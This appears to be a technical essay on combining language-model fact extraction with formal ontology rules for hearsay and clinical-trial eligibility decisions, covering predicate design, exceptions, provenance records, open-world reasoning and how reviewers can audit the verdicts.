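Language models make systematic errors on this condition. *Trace2Policy* (2026), a study of AI agents that revise their own written instructions, began with a page of instructions on the hearsay test and looked for patterns in the mistakes. The model tended to treat statements about the speaker's own state of mind or knowledge as if they were not offered for their truth. If Anna says "I am afraid of Paul" and a party offers this to prove that she was afraid, it is hearsay, although an exception in Rule 803 usually lets the court admit it. The correction needs careful wording, because a simple instruction that all evidence of knowledge is hearsay would get Arthur's remark wrong.

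The formula also has a gap, because its last condition connects the statement to the issue but leaves out the claim *a*. Suppose Arthur had said, "I learned English at school, and Mary robbed the bank." A party could rely on the first half for its truth, or on the whole sentence merely as a sample of his English. The record could list both claims and mark "proves the truth" as true without showing which claim the party relied on. Writing the condition as a relation between a claim and the issue would fix this.

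### What the rule leaves out

The five conditions cover the basic definition of hearsay in Rule 801(a) to (c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 801(d) then removes several kinds of statement from hearsay, even though they meet that definition. Those removed by Rule 801(d)(2) include a party's own statement offered against that party, a statement the party adopted as true, a statement by someone the party had authorised to speak on the subject, and a statement by the party's agent or employee about a matter within the scope of the job.

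Martin's nod is therefore not hearsay when the prosecution offers it against Martin. If James instead sues a nightclub that employs Martin as a doorman, the nod may also be usable against the club, because the punch might fall within the scope of Martin's work. If James sues a club that has no connection with Martin, the nod is hearsay, even though all three cases produce the same five assertions.

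LegalBench would count "hearsay" as the right answer. Hazy Research describes a category of "non-verbal hearsay" that includes assertive conduct such as pointing, and a nod in answer to a question fits it. A system that assumed Martin was the defendant and applied the full rule would therefore be marked wrong, while one that did not include Rule 801(d)(2) would be marked right. High accuracy on this test shows agreement with the short rule, but not that a court would reach the same result.

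The reasoner cannot detect the omission, because it has no predicate for who the parties are. A reviewer who checked each assertion against the officer's account would also miss it, so somebody has to compare the rule with the law.

Adding the missing part requires more than a sixth condition. The extraction step would have to identify the speaker, the party offering the evidence and the opposing party, and many LegalBench items don't give this information. The rule would also need "or", because a statement can belong to a party in different ways, and "not", to express the exclusion. SWRL, the rule language that Sadowski and Chudziak use, joins conditions only with "and". An expert can work around this by writing one rule for each of those ways and asking the model directly whether the statement falls outside all of them. Sadowski and Chudziak tested only simple conjunctions, so their results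 don't show how well the method would handle the longer rule.

A rule that was complete when an expert wrote it can also become incomplete. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), described the old exemption for a witness's earlier inconsistent statements as "very limited". An amendment on December 1, 2026 widened it to all such statements, provided the other side can cross-examine the witness about them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, parties can now use these statements to prove facts at trial, not just to attack the witness's credibility.

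Choosing between the two versions is partly a legal judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court's order applies the amendment to all proceedings that begin after that date, and to pending ones "insofar as just and practicable". For a trial that began in November, a judge has to decide which version is fair. Software that picks the version from the date alone would make that decision without disclosing it.

### How finely to cut the conditions

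An expert also has to decide how much each predicate should cover. For the eligibility task, Sadowski and Chudziak use a rule with three conditions, but two seem only to identify the statement and the trial criteria. The third, "follows from premise", covers the entire question of whether the statement follows from the criteria.

A single "true" can therefore stand for several steps of medical reasoning. Suppose a trial accepts patients whose cancer has lymph node status N0 or N1. The statement that N2 patients cannot take part follows from this only if the reader knows that N2 is a separate status and assumes the list is complete. The record does not store these steps as assertions. A reviewer who disagrees can change "follows from premise" to false, which in effect overrules the decision.

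A "false" is even less informative. Sadowski and Chudziak mention a statement about a mutation in the XIAP gene, paired with a trial whose criteria concern organ function. The criteria don't cover the gene, but the dataset labels the pair a contradiction. So "false" can mean either that the criteria rule something out or that they don't cover it, and a patient who wants to object would need to know which.

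A simple test for this fault is to count, across a set of cases with known answers, how often each predicate's value alone matches the decision. If one predicate matches every time, as "follows from premise" does by design, the other conditions have no effect on the decision.

The hearsay rule does better. *Trace2Policy* gives the make-up of 64 LegalBench items:

| Type of item | Number | Correct decision | Does "proves the truth" alone match the decision? |
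|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken hearsay | 19 | Hearsay | Yes |
| Written or non-verbal hearsay | 6 | Hearsay | Yes |
| Statement offered for another purpose | 14 | Not hearsay | Yes |
| Conduct that asserts nothing | 15 | Not hearsay | Probably, as there is no assertion to prove |
| Statement made in court | 10 | Not hearsay | Probably not, as testimony is usually offered for its truth |

If a model read every item correctly, this one predicate would match the decision in at least 39 of the 64 cases, and probably in about 54. The other conditions matter in the remaining cases, so the record contains more than the verdict. Most of the difficult work is still in deciding whether this one predicate holds.

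An expert could split that predicate into two. The extraction step would first record what the party wants to prove, then whether the evidence would still help prove it if the statement were false. If false, Arthur's remark would still show that he knew English, but Susan's would no longer show that Tom was in town. A reviewer who disagreed with the result could then see whether the model had misidentified the party's purpose or misjudged how the evidence relates to it.

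For the invented trial, the natural choice is to store measurements and dates instead of conclusions. To decide whether a patient "took an anticoagulant in the past 7 days", the model has to count the days without showing its calculation. If the extraction step stored the dates of the last tablet and the screening, the reasoner could count the days, because SWRL includes comparisons and simple arithmetic. The note "stopped last week" gives no exact date, and an empty date field would show that it is missing.

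Finer predicates give the model more questions to answer, and it can get each of them wrong. Sadowski and Chudziak found that asking for opposing pairs, such as "made in court" and "made out of court", lowered accuracy, and they recommend the smallest set of predicates that captures the necessary conditions. This advice is sound when two predicates cover the same question, but it is a weaker argument against splitting a predicate when reasonable people could disagree about its parts, because a reviewer most needs to see those parts.

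### Exceptions to exceptions

Many rules have the form "A, unless B, unless C". The invented trial has a short version. A patient must have taken no anticoagulant in the past 7 days (A), unless the dose was preventive (B). Suppose the protocol added that this exception does not apply to patients who are about to have a biopsy (C). A patient would then meet the criterion if

`A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)`

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Someone who took no anticoagulant passes whatever B and C are. Someone who took a preventive dose passes only if no biopsy is planned.

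Simpson and colleagues tested language models on longer chains, including one from a made-up Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). Those aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not for orbital missions (C). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case (D). The complete condition is

`A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D`

One example is a pilot aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence. A is false because the pilot has no licence, and B is false because of the pilot's age, so C makes no difference. D is true, and the pilot meets the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Simpson and colleagues think the Claude models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

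When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrong rejections fell from 7 to 4 out of 68 cases, but it also wrongly accepted 20 pilots, which it had not done before. Within weeks, after an unannounced change, the same model got 67 of the 68 cases right with the original instructions, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to write such a chain as a formula. A better reason is that the stored values show which exemption applied, so a rejected pilot can contest the number of flight hours rather than a paragraph of prose.

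Writing a rule as a formula makes its mistakes easier to describe. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a proposed formula with the correct one by counting the combinations of facts that each accepts. They call a formula permissive if it accepts every valid combination and some invalid ones, and strict if it accepts only valid combinations but misses some. A formula that makes both errors is "incomparable" with the correct one.

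The four yes-or-no conditions in the spacecraft rule have 16 possible combinations, and the rule accepts 13 of them. If the writer forgets C, the formula accepts 14, because it lets through older pilots on orbital missions who meet neither A nor D. If the writer forgets D, it accepts only 10. If the writer forgets both, it accepts 12, but one of those is wrong and it rejects two valid combinations. Comparing only the totals would hide these errors because 12 is close to the correct 13. These counts also give every combination equal weight, although some may almost never occur.

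The short hearsay rule is permissive in this sense because it labels as hearsay everything that the full Rule 801 does, plus the statements that Rule 801(d) exempts. A permissive definition of hearsay makes it harder for a party to get its evidence admitted.

Exceptions can also be written as separate rules. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general rule, a second rule with the opposite conclusion, and an instruction that the second overrides the first when the second rule's condition holds. Logicians call rules that can be overridden in this way defeasible. Separate rules are easier to check against a statute because each exception can keep its own place and wording, whereas a single formula merges them.

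The version of this idea in Nananukul and colleagues would make a poor audit trail, though. A language model writes the logic program, and the software discards any part that does not compile. If the discarded part is an exception, the general rule remains without it. A language model then reads what is left and gives the final answer, which may not follow from the program. The method was more accurate than the alternatives on contracts, tax law, clinical trial reports and a fantasy game. It helped least with exceptions, where the gain over the strongest alternative was at most 5.5%, compared with 13.2% for "if–then" statements and 10.2% for negation.

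### The limits of guaranteed execution

Simpson and colleagues divide rule-based decision-making into three levels: finding the right source text, turning it into formal rules, and executing those rules on the facts of a case. They guarantee only the execution. If the system misses a section of the law or formalises it wrongly, it will produce the same wrong answer every time.

All three authors are from Aethis, which develops the system they describe and is testing it in a UK immigration pilot. They nevertheless state this limit clearly, and it applies equally to their competitors' systems. With the hearsay rule, software can go wrong in two ways even when the reasoner works perfectly. If it still has last month's version of Rule 801(d), the source is wrong. If it has the whole rule but encodes only the basic definition, the formalisation is faulty.

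Simpson and colleagues designed their system to make errors in the earlier levels easier to find. A language model drafts each rule and cites the provision it used, such as a paragraph of a schedule to the British Nationality Act. The software then checks that the provision exists and stores a direct quotation from it. If the model gives no valid citation, the software looks for the passage with the most similar meaning, though they warn that it may pick a closely related but incorrect clause. A citation helps a lawyer check what the rule contains, but it is less helpful for noticing a missing exception, which has no citation.

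The same limit applies to the system's perfect scores. It answered all 225 cases in the company's main benchmark correctly, but the benchmark uses the formal rules as its answer key. For one set of 56 citizenship cases, a program generated the expected answers from the formula. Such a test shows only that the engine executes its rules, and there was already little doubt that it did.

LegalBench provides a more independent check, because other people wrote its questions and answers. On 47 hearsay items, a version of the system in which a language model extracts the facts got 45 right, compared with 35 to 40 for three language models working alone. But Simpson and colleagues had used the full set of test items while refining their instructions, so the score probably overstates how well the system would do on new ones. They also based the rule on LegalBench's task description, so it ignores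 exceptions, as the benchmark does.

In the benchmark of 225 cases, the company's system received the facts as structured fields, such as age and number of flight hours. A classifier that starts from a patient's chart needs a language model to fill in those fields. This step adds a fourth possible source of error, which the guarantee also does not cover.

### Testing a rule before anyone uses it

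Language models can draft rules, and experts may find it quicker to correct a draft than to start from nothing. Bortolotti and colleagues found that models often produced formulas similar to those of human experts, although the quality depended on how detailed the description was. Their test made the task easier by giving each model a complete list of variables. Someone writing a hearsay rule must first realise that the opposing party's identity is a variable.

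The main safeguard in Simpson and colleagues is a set of test cases written by experts in the field. Each case contains some facts and the outcome the expert expects, which can be "eligible", "ineligible" or "undetermined". Some cases are ordinary, and others fall exactly on a threshold or involve several exceptions at once. A rule has to pass all of them before anyone uses it, and again after every revision, so that a change in one provision does not break another unnoticed.

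A test set for the hearsay rule could begin like this:

| Test case | Five-condition rule | Rule 801 since December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's remark that Tom was in town, offered to prove that he was | Hearsay | Hearsay |
| Arthur's remark in English, offered to prove that he knew English | Not hearsay | Not hearsay |
| Martin's nod, offered by the prosecution against Martin | Hearsay | Not hearsay |
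| Martin's nod, offered in a lawsuit between two strangers | Hearsay | Hearsay |
| A witness's earlier statement to the police, offered for its truth after the witness contradicts it in court and faces cross-examination about it | Hearsay | Not hearsay |

An ordinary hearsay case and a trick question both pass, so a short test set could easily miss the problem. Only someone who already knows about Rule 801(d) would think to add the third and fifth cases. The experts should therefore write the expected answers from the law, with a short justification for each, before they see the software's output. Simpson and colleagues did this for their later insurance cases, but the author who wrote them was not a lawyer, and no insurance professional has checked them. An immigration solicitor on their team wrote the citizenship cases. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that computer scientists, not lawyers,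 wrote the definitions in their first hearsay system.

A good test set contains both prepared facts and ordinary text. A prepared fact such as "out of court: true" tests only the formula, while a paragraph about a witness who testified at an earlier trial also tests the description that defines "out of court" for the model. If the decision is right on the prepared facts but wrong on the paragraph, the problem is probably in the description or the model's reading of it.

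Some terms are hard to test this way because experts disagree about where the terms stop applying. Lawyers call this "open texture". A nod is clearly an assertion and opening an umbrella is not, but a smile, a shrug or a long silence after an accusation could be either. Trial protocols have the same problem with phrases such as "clinically significant". A formula must give a yes or no for each borderline case, but writing one does not make the term more precise.

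Sadowski and Chudziak leave such terms to the plain-English descriptions, which experts can refine as interpretations change, without changing the formula. That is probably the best place for them, but the formula alone is then an incomplete statement of the rule. If an expert rewrites the description of "statement" so that it covers silence, the same evidence can become hearsay even though the formula is the same. A hospital or court that wants to explain an old decision therefore has to keep the descriptions as well as the formula, with the date of every change. For borderline terms, the software could also pass the question to a person and record the answer under that person's name.

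## Storing what the model extracted

The language model receives the plain-English descriptions in two prompts, one for entities and one for assertions. Sadowski and Chudziak keep the text for both prompts in the ontology file, so an expert who edits a description there also changes the prompt. The model's replies are the only record of how it interpreted the source, and they contain less information than a reviewer needs.

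### What the two prompts return

The entity prompt lists the types of entity to look for, each with a name, a description with hints for recognising it, and a matching class in the ontology. For example, the description of "statement" mentions purposeful actions such as nodding. For each type, the model returns the words it found, an identifier such as `s1`, and an explanation. If the text contains nothing of that type, the field for the words stays empty.

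The assertion prompt then lists the predicates to evaluate for the things the model has just identified. For each predicate, the model returns the identifiers involved, a true-or-false answer and its stated reason. Software checks that the reply has the right format, but this check would accept "preventive dose: false" whether or not the chart mentioned a dose.

For Martin's nod, Sadowski and Chudziak's earlier system copied "Martin punched James" as the claim that the nod conveys. Those words occur only once in the item, in the clause about what the parties dispute. The officer's question appears only as "if he did so". The model interpreted the nod sensibly, but the words it copied describe the dispute, not the nod. A reviewer who sees only the copied words could easily miss this, but their position in the text would reveal it.

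Some systems record where their evidence appears in the source. *TrialGPT*, a program for matching patients to trials, returns the number of each chart sentence it relied on. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a newer matching system called VERDICT, includes an example about a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea. TrialGPT cites two sentences for his symptoms but none for his medication history, for which it answers "not enough information".

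### What one entry needs

A sufficient entry for one assertion would have these fields:

| Field | What it holds | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The predicate, the things it concerns and the value | See what the reasoner received |
| Quotation and position | The exact words, with their start and end in the source | Find the passage and read what surrounds it |
| Document version | The copy of the chart or transcript that the model read | Tell a misreading from a later edit to the chart |
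| Model | The full identifier, with a date if there is one | Know which system answered |
| Prompt version | The exact descriptions and instructions | See what the model understood by "statement" |
| Settings | Randomness, length limit, reasoning effort | Set up the same run again |
| Time | When the model answered | Put events in order |
| Stated reason | The model's explanation, word for word | Compare the explanation with the passage |
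| Correction | The new value, who or what changed it, when and why | See both the old reading and the new one |

The name in the model field may not identify exactly which model was used. A provider might change the model behind an undated name, and the record would look the same before and after. Sadowski and Chudziak list one of their models with a date, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and another without one, `gpt-5.2`.

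Settings vary between models too. Sadowski and Chudziak set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero where the model allowed it. In the VERDICT experiments, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini accepted only the default value. The temperature field therefore has to allow for "default, not adjustable".

Corrections can also come from software. VERDICT checks whether the extracted facts are consistent, for example whether a patient's current condition also appears in the patient's history. If they conflict, another model call rereads the chart and may change some values. This happened for about 27% of the patient–trial pairs in one set of experiments. If the new values overwrote the old ones, the model's original reading would be lost before anyone had seen it.

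### Attaching the fields to an assertion

Ontology stores hold data as triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. "The nod is an out-of-court statement" fits in one triple, but that triple has no room for a quotation or a time. One solution is reification, which uses four more triples to describe the original one and adds the evidence to that description. Dobriy (2025) uses it to attach evidence to extracted facts, such as Jonathan Harker's acquaintance with Count Dracula.

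A named graph needs less overhead. It is a container for one or more triples that has its own identifier, so other triples can describe the container. PROV-O, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides terms for those descriptions. It distinguishes entities (such as documents and assertions), activities (such as one run of the extraction step) and agents (people, organisations or software). The entry for one of Martin's assertions could begin like this:

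```
:a2 { :nod rdf:type :OutOfCourtStatement . }

:a2    prov:wasGeneratedBy     :run17 ;
       prov:wasDerivedFrom     :quotation2 .

:run17 prov:used               :item-v1 , :prompt-v5 ;
       prov:wasAssociatedWith  :model-20261101 ;
       prov:endedAtTime        "2026-12-02T09:40:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .
```

The first line puts the assertion in a graph named `a2`. The next two link that graph to the run that produced it and the quotation it is based on. The remaining lines list the run's document, prompt, model and finish time. All assertions from the same run can share these lines.

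PROV-O has no terms for a model's temperature setting or the position of a quotation. Another W3C vocabulary, Web Annotation, can record exact quotations with their start and end points, but a hospital would have to define the remaining fields itself.

If a coordinator corrects a value, the new assertion gets its own graph. `prov:wasRevisionOf` links it to the old one, and `prov:wasAttributedTo` links it to the coordinator. Both graphs stay in the store, so the software must load only the current one into the reasoner. Otherwise the reasoner would receive conflicting values for the same fact.

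These links document the process but not the model's reasons for an answer. `prov:used` means the run had access to the document, but the model may have relied on something else. Language models cannot currently trace their output back to the data they learned from (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*). If a model answered Martin's item from a near-copy in its training data, the entry would contain the same triples.

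### When nothing is stored

OWL, the ontology language that Sadowski and Chudziak use, makes the open-world assumption, which means that if an assertion is absent, its truth is unknown. Most databases make the closed-world assumption instead and treat whatever they don't contain as false.

Sadowski and Chudziak note that the difference between unknown and false hardly matters for their own rules, because a missing assertion stops a rule from applying either way.

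The difference between the closed-world and open-world assumptions matters a great deal for a criterion about something that did not happen, such as the invented trial's ban on recent anticoagulants. Suppose another patient's chart never mentions anticoagulants. Under the closed-world assumption, the reasoner infers that the patient took none and meets the criterion. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner cannot infer this, so the patient meets the criterion only if the store explicitly contains "took none".

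A store with only positive findings also causes trouble for reviewers. If "made out of court" is absent from a file, the model may have answered false, the text may not have addressed the question, or the prompt used that day may not have included it. A lawyer would respond differently to each case, but the files would be identical. Sadowski and Chudziak's model does return an explicit "false", but that answer is lost if the software turns only the "true" answers into assertions and discards the original reply. Storing "false" answers as negative assertions, which OWL supports, would preserve them, as would keeping the whole reply.

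In May 2026, an anonymous reviewer for the *Semantic Web* journal complained that Sadowski and Chudziak's paper left unclear how the system handles incomplete, empty or invented assertions under the open-world assumption. They have since submitted a revised version, which demonstrates consistency checking and is still under review. Consistency checking can catch contradictions, but it would miss an invented dose that contradicts nothing.

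Another reviewer asked whether the open-world assumption makes rules apply when the evidence is ambiguous. Over the three tasks, the system found 84.7% of the true cases, while a model given solved examples found 69.0%. However, 79.4% of the system's positive verdicts were correct, compared with 85.3% of the model's. The assumption cannot explain the false positives, because an unknown condition never completes a rule. More likely, the model tends to answer "true" when the text is unclear. In Sadowski and Chudziak's earlier study, Llama 3.3 70B found every hearsay item, but only 48% of its hearsay verdicts were correct. Pairing each predicate with its opposite was meant to counter this tendency, with mixed results.

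### Observed, imputed or unresolved

VERDICT gives each condition a status as well as a value. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* defines an entry as

`r = (v, q, e, a)`

where *v* is the value, *q* the status, *e* the evidence from the chart, and *a* a record of any assumption. There are three possible statuses:

| Status | When it applies | Value | Evidence | Assumption record |
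|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The chart determines the value | From the chart | The passage | Empty |
| Imputed | The chart doesn't, but a missing-data policy does | From the policy | Empty | The policy and how it applied |
| Unresolved | Neither does | Unknown | Empty | Empty |

A missing-data policy could be, for example, to assume that a patient has no pacemaker unless the chart mentions one. Storing the policy with each value lets a doctor who disagrees with the policy find every patient it affected.

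Policies can be more general. *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that searches for suitable trials and assumes that anything important about the patient will be in the chart. If the chart lists only "appendicitis", the patient can still match a trial for acute appendicitis, because a doctor might leave out "acute", but not one for ruptured appendicitis with pus, which a doctor would have recorded. The system uses a language model to assess which omissions are plausible and stores the assessments so that an expert can review them. The assumption is reasonable for a condition that a doctor is treating, but less so for a tablet that another clinic prescribed.

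Just over half of VERDICT's apparent errors came from missing data. On 363 patient–trial pairs from a public test set, VERDICT, using GPT-5 mini, differed from the reference answer in 59 cases. In 31 of them, it interpreted the criteria correctly but filled a gap in the chart differently from the people who wrote the answers. The test set has no written policy for such gaps, so it is hard to say which answer was wrong.

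Including a policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Two systems in which a language model makes the whole decision reached the result the policy required in only 65–68% of cases when the prompt contained the policy. This rose to 71–81% when software picked the relevant policy for each gap and a separate model call filled in the value. A language model also fills in VERDICT's imputed values, so the label "imputed" identifies the policy but doesn't prove that the model applied it correctly.

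The label is still more dependable than the summary that VERDICT writes for doctors. In the sleep apnoea example, the summary lists "no change in medications affecting sleepiness" as a criterion the boy meets, but later includes changes in the same medications among the points to confirm at his visit. The chart doesn't mention the subject, so the first entry probably presents an assumption as a finding.

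Unresolved values can also lead different systems to opposite decisions. VERDICT classifies a patient as eligible if some possible set of values for the unresolved conditions would satisfy the criteria. It classified a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung as eligible, although his age was the only medical requirement it could confirm and 12 points remained unresolved. Sadowski and Chudziak's reasoner would not have placed him in an "eligible" class, because their rules require every condition to be met. The record should therefore include how the system treats unresolved values.

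The scheme has no evidence field for unresolved entries. For the patient on apixaban, the entry therefore omits the phrase "stopped last week" from the chart, even though it rules out a last tablet from a month ago. An unresolved entry should keep the passage that came closest to settling the question.

### The two records in full

The records below combine the fields of a sufficient entry with VERDICT's statuses and add a fourth status, "interpreted", for values that go beyond the quoted words. Martin's assertions and reasons come from Sadowski and Chudziak. The details of both runs and the patient's documents are invented.

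| Run details | Martin's nod | Trial patient |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Test item, version 1 | Clinic note of December 2, 2026, version 1; laboratory report of July 2, 2026, version 1 |
| Model | `model-20261101` | `model-20261101` |
| Prompts | Hearsay entities, version 3; hearsay assertions, version 5 | Trial entities, version 2; trial assertions, version 4 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 2,000 tokens (word pieces) | The same |
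| Time | December 2, 2026, 09:40 | December 2, 2026, 14:05 |
| Missing-data policy | None | K1: the latest kidney result counts as current for six months |

In Martin's record, `s1` is the smile and nod (words 12–27 of the item), `a1` is the claim that Martin punched James (words 6–8), and `l1` is the disputed issue (words 2–8). Real software would count characters, but words are easier to follow here.

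| Assertion | Value and status | Quotation and position | Stated reason, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s1` is a statement | True, interpreted | "smiled and nodded when asked", words 13–17 | He answered a direct question on purpose |
| `s1` was made out of court | True, observed | "by an officer on the scene", words 22–27 | It happened at the scene |
| `s1` asserts `a1` | True, interpreted | "if he did so", words 18–21 | The nod affirms the punch |
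| `s1` is introduced for `l1` | True, observed | "On the issue of whether", words 1–5 | It serves to settle the dispute |
| `s1` goes to prove the truth of `a1` | True, interpreted | None states the purpose | It isn't offered to show his state of mind |

Nobody has corrected this record. A reviewer can use the statuses to find three assertions where the model had to fill in missing information: what Martin intended, what he conveyed, and why a party would offer the evidence.

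For the patient, the extraction step stores dates and measurements before it answers the trial's conditions:

| Assertion | Value and status | Quotation and position, or policy | Stated reason, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at least 18 | True, observed | "61-year-old", clinic note, line 1 | The patient is 61 |
| Latest eGFR | 52 on July 2, observed | "eGFR 52", laboratory report, line 4 | This is the only result |
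| Current eGFR at least 45 | True, imputed | Policy K1 | The result is five months old |
| Last apixaban tablet | November 23–29, interpreted | "stopped last week", clinic note, line 6 | The note is from a Wednesday |
| Anticoagulant in the past 7 days | Unknown, unresolved | "stopped last week", clinic note, line 6 | The range crosses the limit |
| At a preventive dose | Unknown, unresolved | No dose in either document | The chart gives no dose |

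On December 2 at 16:30, after phoning the patient, the trial coordinator corrected the date of the last tablet from "November 23–29" to "November 23" and changed "anticoagulant in the past 7 days" from unknown to false. The reason on file is "patient's report by telephone". The dose is still unresolved.

The doctor's "last week" could mean November 23–29 if the week starts on Monday, or November 22–28 if it starts on Sunday. If the doctor meant "within the last seven days", the patient took the tablet too recently, unless the dose was preventive. The note supports all three readings, so the entry has to include the one the model chose. The protocol also doesn't say whether November 25, exactly seven days before the visit, counts.

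For the kidney result, the hospital had to decide what counts as current. Zhou and colleagues attach labels such as "current" to measurements, so that a trial can require, for example, a current value for long-term blood sugar below 7.0. If a model attached that label to the July result and the store left out the date, nobody could see how old the result was. The patient meets the criterion under the six-month limit in policy K1, but a three-month limit would leave it unresolved. The entry shows that the hospital chose the six-month limit.

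### Privacy and legal privilege

Every field that helps a reviewer also creates another copy of sensitive information. Prompts are the easiest place to reduce this copying. A hospital that stored the full text of each model call would copy the entire chart each time, when it needs only one copy of the instructions and a reference to the document version. Short quotations are worth keeping, because a reference becomes useless if the chart system overwrites old versions. The model's stated reasons need more caution, because they can include a diagnosis unrelated to the criterion.

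The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and necessity is hardest to judge for patients who never join the trial. They need the detailed entry to discover that the software guessed a dose, but they may not want a research team to keep their medical details for decades. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full entry while they can still object, then reduce it to the decision and the criterion that caused it.

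Extraction itself can expose data before the hospital stores anything. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested VERDICT on made-up patients and warns that using it on real charts would send protected health information to outside companies. A hospital might avoid this by running a small open model itself. One that ran on a single graphics card reached an F1 of 0.829 after extra training, practically the same as GPT-5 mini's 0.828, though real charts are longer and messier than the test cases.

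The same paper argues that a missing-data policy is a value judgment. A rule that counts undocumented facts against patients will exclude more people with sparse records, and how much a chart contains depends partly on language, insurance and continuity of care. Checking for this effect requires comparing groups of patients, and therefore keeping some of the personal data that a privacy officer might prefer to delete.

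In a lawsuit, the most useful entries may also be the most confidential. American law generally protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, most strongly their own thinking about the case. An entry such as "The nod goes to prove that Martin punched James" reveals how a party plans to use the evidence, while "The nod took place at the scene" is a fact that the other side can learn from the officer. A law firm could store these two kinds of assertion separately, so that it can hand over the facts without revealing its strategy. The firm would find it much harder to withhold either kind if it offered the classifier's verdict as evidence, because the other side could argue that it needs the entries to test the verdict.

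## Deriving the decision and querying the record

Martin's record holds five assertions but no verdict. The reasoner produces the verdict by looking for values that satisfy every condition of the hearsay rule at once.

### How the rule fires

In the rule, a name that begins with a question mark is a variable. It can stand for anything in the store, but it must stand for the same thing throughout the rule.

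| Condition in the rule | Match in Martin's record |
|---|---|
| `Statement(?s)` | `s1`, the smile and nod |
| `OutOfCourtStatement(?s)` | `s1` |
| `hasAssertion(?s, ?a)` | `s1` with `a1`, the claim that Martin punched James |
| `introducedForLegalIssue(?s, ?l)` | `s1` with `l1`, the disputed issue |
| `provesTruthOfAssertion(?s, ?l)` | `s1` with `l1` |

Every condition has a match when `?s` is `s1`, `?a` is `a1` and `?l` is `l1`. The rule then fires, meaning the reasoner adds the conclusion `Hearsay(s1)` to its set of facts about the case.

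The repeated `?l` can lead to a wrong classification. In plain English, the fifth assertion is that the nod goes to prove the truth of the claim, `a1`, but Sadowski and Chudziak's rule has the issue, `l1`, in that position. If the software stored `a1` there, `?l` would have to be `l1` in one condition and `a1` in the next, so the rule would not fire. The software would then classify the nod as "not hearsay", although a reviewer reading the five entries in plain English would find nothing missing.

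Martin's file is short, but a patient's file may contain dozens of assertions, most of which have no bearing on the decision. Ontology tools can reduce such a file to a justification, a set of assertions, definitions and rules that is enough to produce the conclusion but would not be if any item were removed. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2023), in *Why Not?*, note that justifications are easier to compute than full step-by-step proofs and still identify the items responsible. Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, computes them with "black-box" methods, which run the reasoner repeatedly without examining how it works. The simplest such method removes one item at a time and reruns the reasoner, restoring the item only if the conclusion disappears. Once it has tried every item, those that remain form a justification.

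A verdict can have more than one minimal set, and the sets can differ in size. Martin's verdict has at least two. Both contain the rule and the last four assertions in the table. One also contains the stored assertion that `s1` is a statement, while the other contains the ontology's definition that every out-of-court statement is a statement, which makes the stored assertion unnecessary.

If a reviewer doubts that Martin meant anything by his smile and nod, they might delete "`s1` is a statement" and run the reasoner again. The result is still "hearsay", because another minimal set of facts supports it. A correction reverses the verdict only if it removes a fact from every minimal set that supports it, as deleting "made out of court" would. A tool that displays only one set can therefore mislead a reviewer about which correction would matter. To find the others, the tool has to remove a member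 of the first set and search again.

### When the rule does not fire

A party offers Arthur's remark in English about the bank robbery to prove that he knew the language. If the extraction step is correct, nothing matches the rule's last condition, so the rule doesn't fire. The reasoner derives nothing, and the software reports "not hearsay" because the remark is absent from the class `Hearsay`.

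A reviewer can check the derivation of a positive verdict line by line. For a negative verdict, the reviewer has to find out which condition had no match and why, because the output would be the same if the model had missed a fact that the text contains.

Alrabbaa and colleagues built Evee, an extension to Protégé that explains why an expected conclusion doesn't follow from an ontology. One of its methods draws a counterexample, a possible situation in which everything in the ontology is true but the conclusion is false. They tested it on an incomplete pizza ontology, which didn't imply that a "spicy American" is a spicy pizza. The drawing also revealed an unexpected mistake, a topping that was both mozzarella and tomato, which was possible because the ontology didn't declare that nothing can be both a cheese and a vegetable. A hearsay ontology with separate classes for statements made in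 court and out of court needs a similar declaration, or the reasoner will accept a statement that belongs to both.

Evee's other method, abduction, works out what someone would have to add for the conclusion to follow. If *O* is the ontology with its stored assertions and *P* is the missing conclusion, abduction looks for a set of additions *H* such that

`O ∪ H ⊨ P`

where ∪ means "together with" and ⊨ means "entails". Adding *P* itself would always work, so the user has to exclude some terms from the answer. For Arthur's remark, with the term "hearsay" excluded, an answer would be "the remark goes to prove the truth of what it asserts". A lawyer can see that this is false, so the negative verdict is sound. If the answer for another remark were "it was made out of court", and the speaker had made it to his brother at home, the extraction step would be at fault.

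Evee could not do this for the hearsay rule as written. Its counterexample tools ignore assertions about particular cases, and its abduction tools use simpler logics that cannot express the requirement that two links lead to the same issue. For a rule that joins five conditions with "and", a few lines of ordinary code can fill the gap by listing the conditions that have no match.

Negative verdicts could also have their own rules, such as "testimony at the current trial is not hearsay". W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), a draft rule language, offers a shortcut called negation as failure, in which a rule applies when a pattern has no match in the store. The software first completes every rule that could produce a match, so the order of the rules does not affect the result. An expert could use this to classify a statement as "not hearsay" if no other rule had classified it as hearsay. The derivation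 of that verdict would be useless, however, because its only ground would be that the store contained no match.

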